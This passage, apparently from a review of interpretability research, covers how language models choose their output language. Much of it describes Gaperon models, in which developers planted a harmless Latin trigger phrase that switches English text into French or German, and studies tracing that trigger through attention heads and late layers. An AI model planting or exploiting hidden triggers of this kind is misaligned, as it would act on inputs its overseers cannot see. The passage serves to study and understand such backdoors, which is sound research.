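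The last row has weaker support, because copying rarely changed one related language into another. In Gemma, it switched at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The logit lens also suggests that the output language is chosen late. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens together had at most 10% probability until layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the end. During translation into Nynorsk, common English function words reached 47% at layer 22 before falling to 3%. This supports an English default, although the logit lens can exaggerate the role of English.

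These layers also may not be where the model computes the language or the content. If researchers copy a signal into an early layer, later layers may read the original prompt again and overwrite it, so copying may begin to work only at layers where the signal is no longer overwritten. Qian and Scherrer likewise caution that their method shows what the last position carries at each layer, not where the model computes it.

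They also tried to reproduce the switches in Gemma by editing sparse autoencoder features. For the switch to English, at most 5% of the edited model's outputs were in English, about the same as with no edit. For Swedish and Nynorsk, 50 features could account for more than 90% of the difference between the averages, but editing the selected features did not switch the language.

### A phrase that switches the language

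Gaperon is a family of models trained mainly on French and English. During training, its developers planted a harmless switch that makes the models continue an English text in French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. Another phrase switches them to German. Because researchers know exactly what triggers the change, they can trace the change through the model.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the real phrases with fake ones of the same length in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They copied activations from runs with the real phrase into runs with a fake one, and measured whether the first word of a French or German continuation became more likely. The copied activations had their full effect at the phrase's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The German phrase in the smallest model was an exception,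 because its signal reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

They then looked for the attention heads that carry the signal. For each head, they took its average output after the real phrase, inserted it into runs with a fake phrase, and measured the same change in probability. To find the heads that normally represent the output language, they repeated this without any planted phrase, taking the average outputs from French text and inserting them into runs on English text. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects in each test.

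The two sets of ten heads had between three and eight in common, depending on the model and language (a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 to 0.66). Randomly shuffled sets shared almost none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads for ordinary French, German, Italian and Spanish also overlapped, with each pair of languages sharing five to eight. This suggests that the model controls these languages partly through the same heads, much as Gurgurov and colleagues found heads in Llama that switch the script in several languages. But all four languages use the Latin script, and the choice of ten heads is somewhat arbitrary.

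*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French switch through the later layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the phrase's tokens at its last position, and none contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The three words trigger the switch in almost any order, but scrambling the tokens within and between them usually prevents it.

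From there, the signal stays at the last position. When the researchers replaced the activations at that position in any single layer with those from a run with a corrupted phrase, the switch almost disappeared. Yet probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the end. The last feed-forward layer accounted for about 62% of the rise in French scores relative to English ones.

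Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French, but their measurements do not establish this. The French direction varied greatly between sentence pairs after layer 5, so in the layers where the probes failed to detect the signal, there was no stable French direction to compare it with.

The probe result also has a simpler explanation. The probes were trained on ordinary French and English sentences, where the next word is in the same language as the text before it. A prompt that ends with the planted phrase is still English text followed by some Latin, so a probe that detects the input language should classify it as English, even if the model is about to write French. The same mismatch occurs when a user asks in English for an answer in French. Running the probes on such prompts would show whether the signal is specific to the planted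 phrase or part of how the model normally changes language.

The two accounts are compatible, because heads that normally help to select French could carry the planted signal even if a probe does not yet classify the activations as French. Both studies also point to layer 17 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Lasnier and colleagues found a head there with a strong effect for both the French and German phrases, while Kulumba and colleagues attributed about 22% of the French switch to that layer's attention. That share varied widely between prompts, and disabling the layer's attention did not reliably stop the switch.

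For ordinary language control, the first study offers evidence that languages share some heads, and the second suggests that a model can be about to change language without a standard language probe detecting it. The large role of the last feed-forward layer fits with Nie and colleagues' success in changing the output language through late neurons. But neither Gaperon study measured how well the model writes ordinary French without the shared heads or the last feed-forward layer, so we don't know how much ordinary French depends on them.
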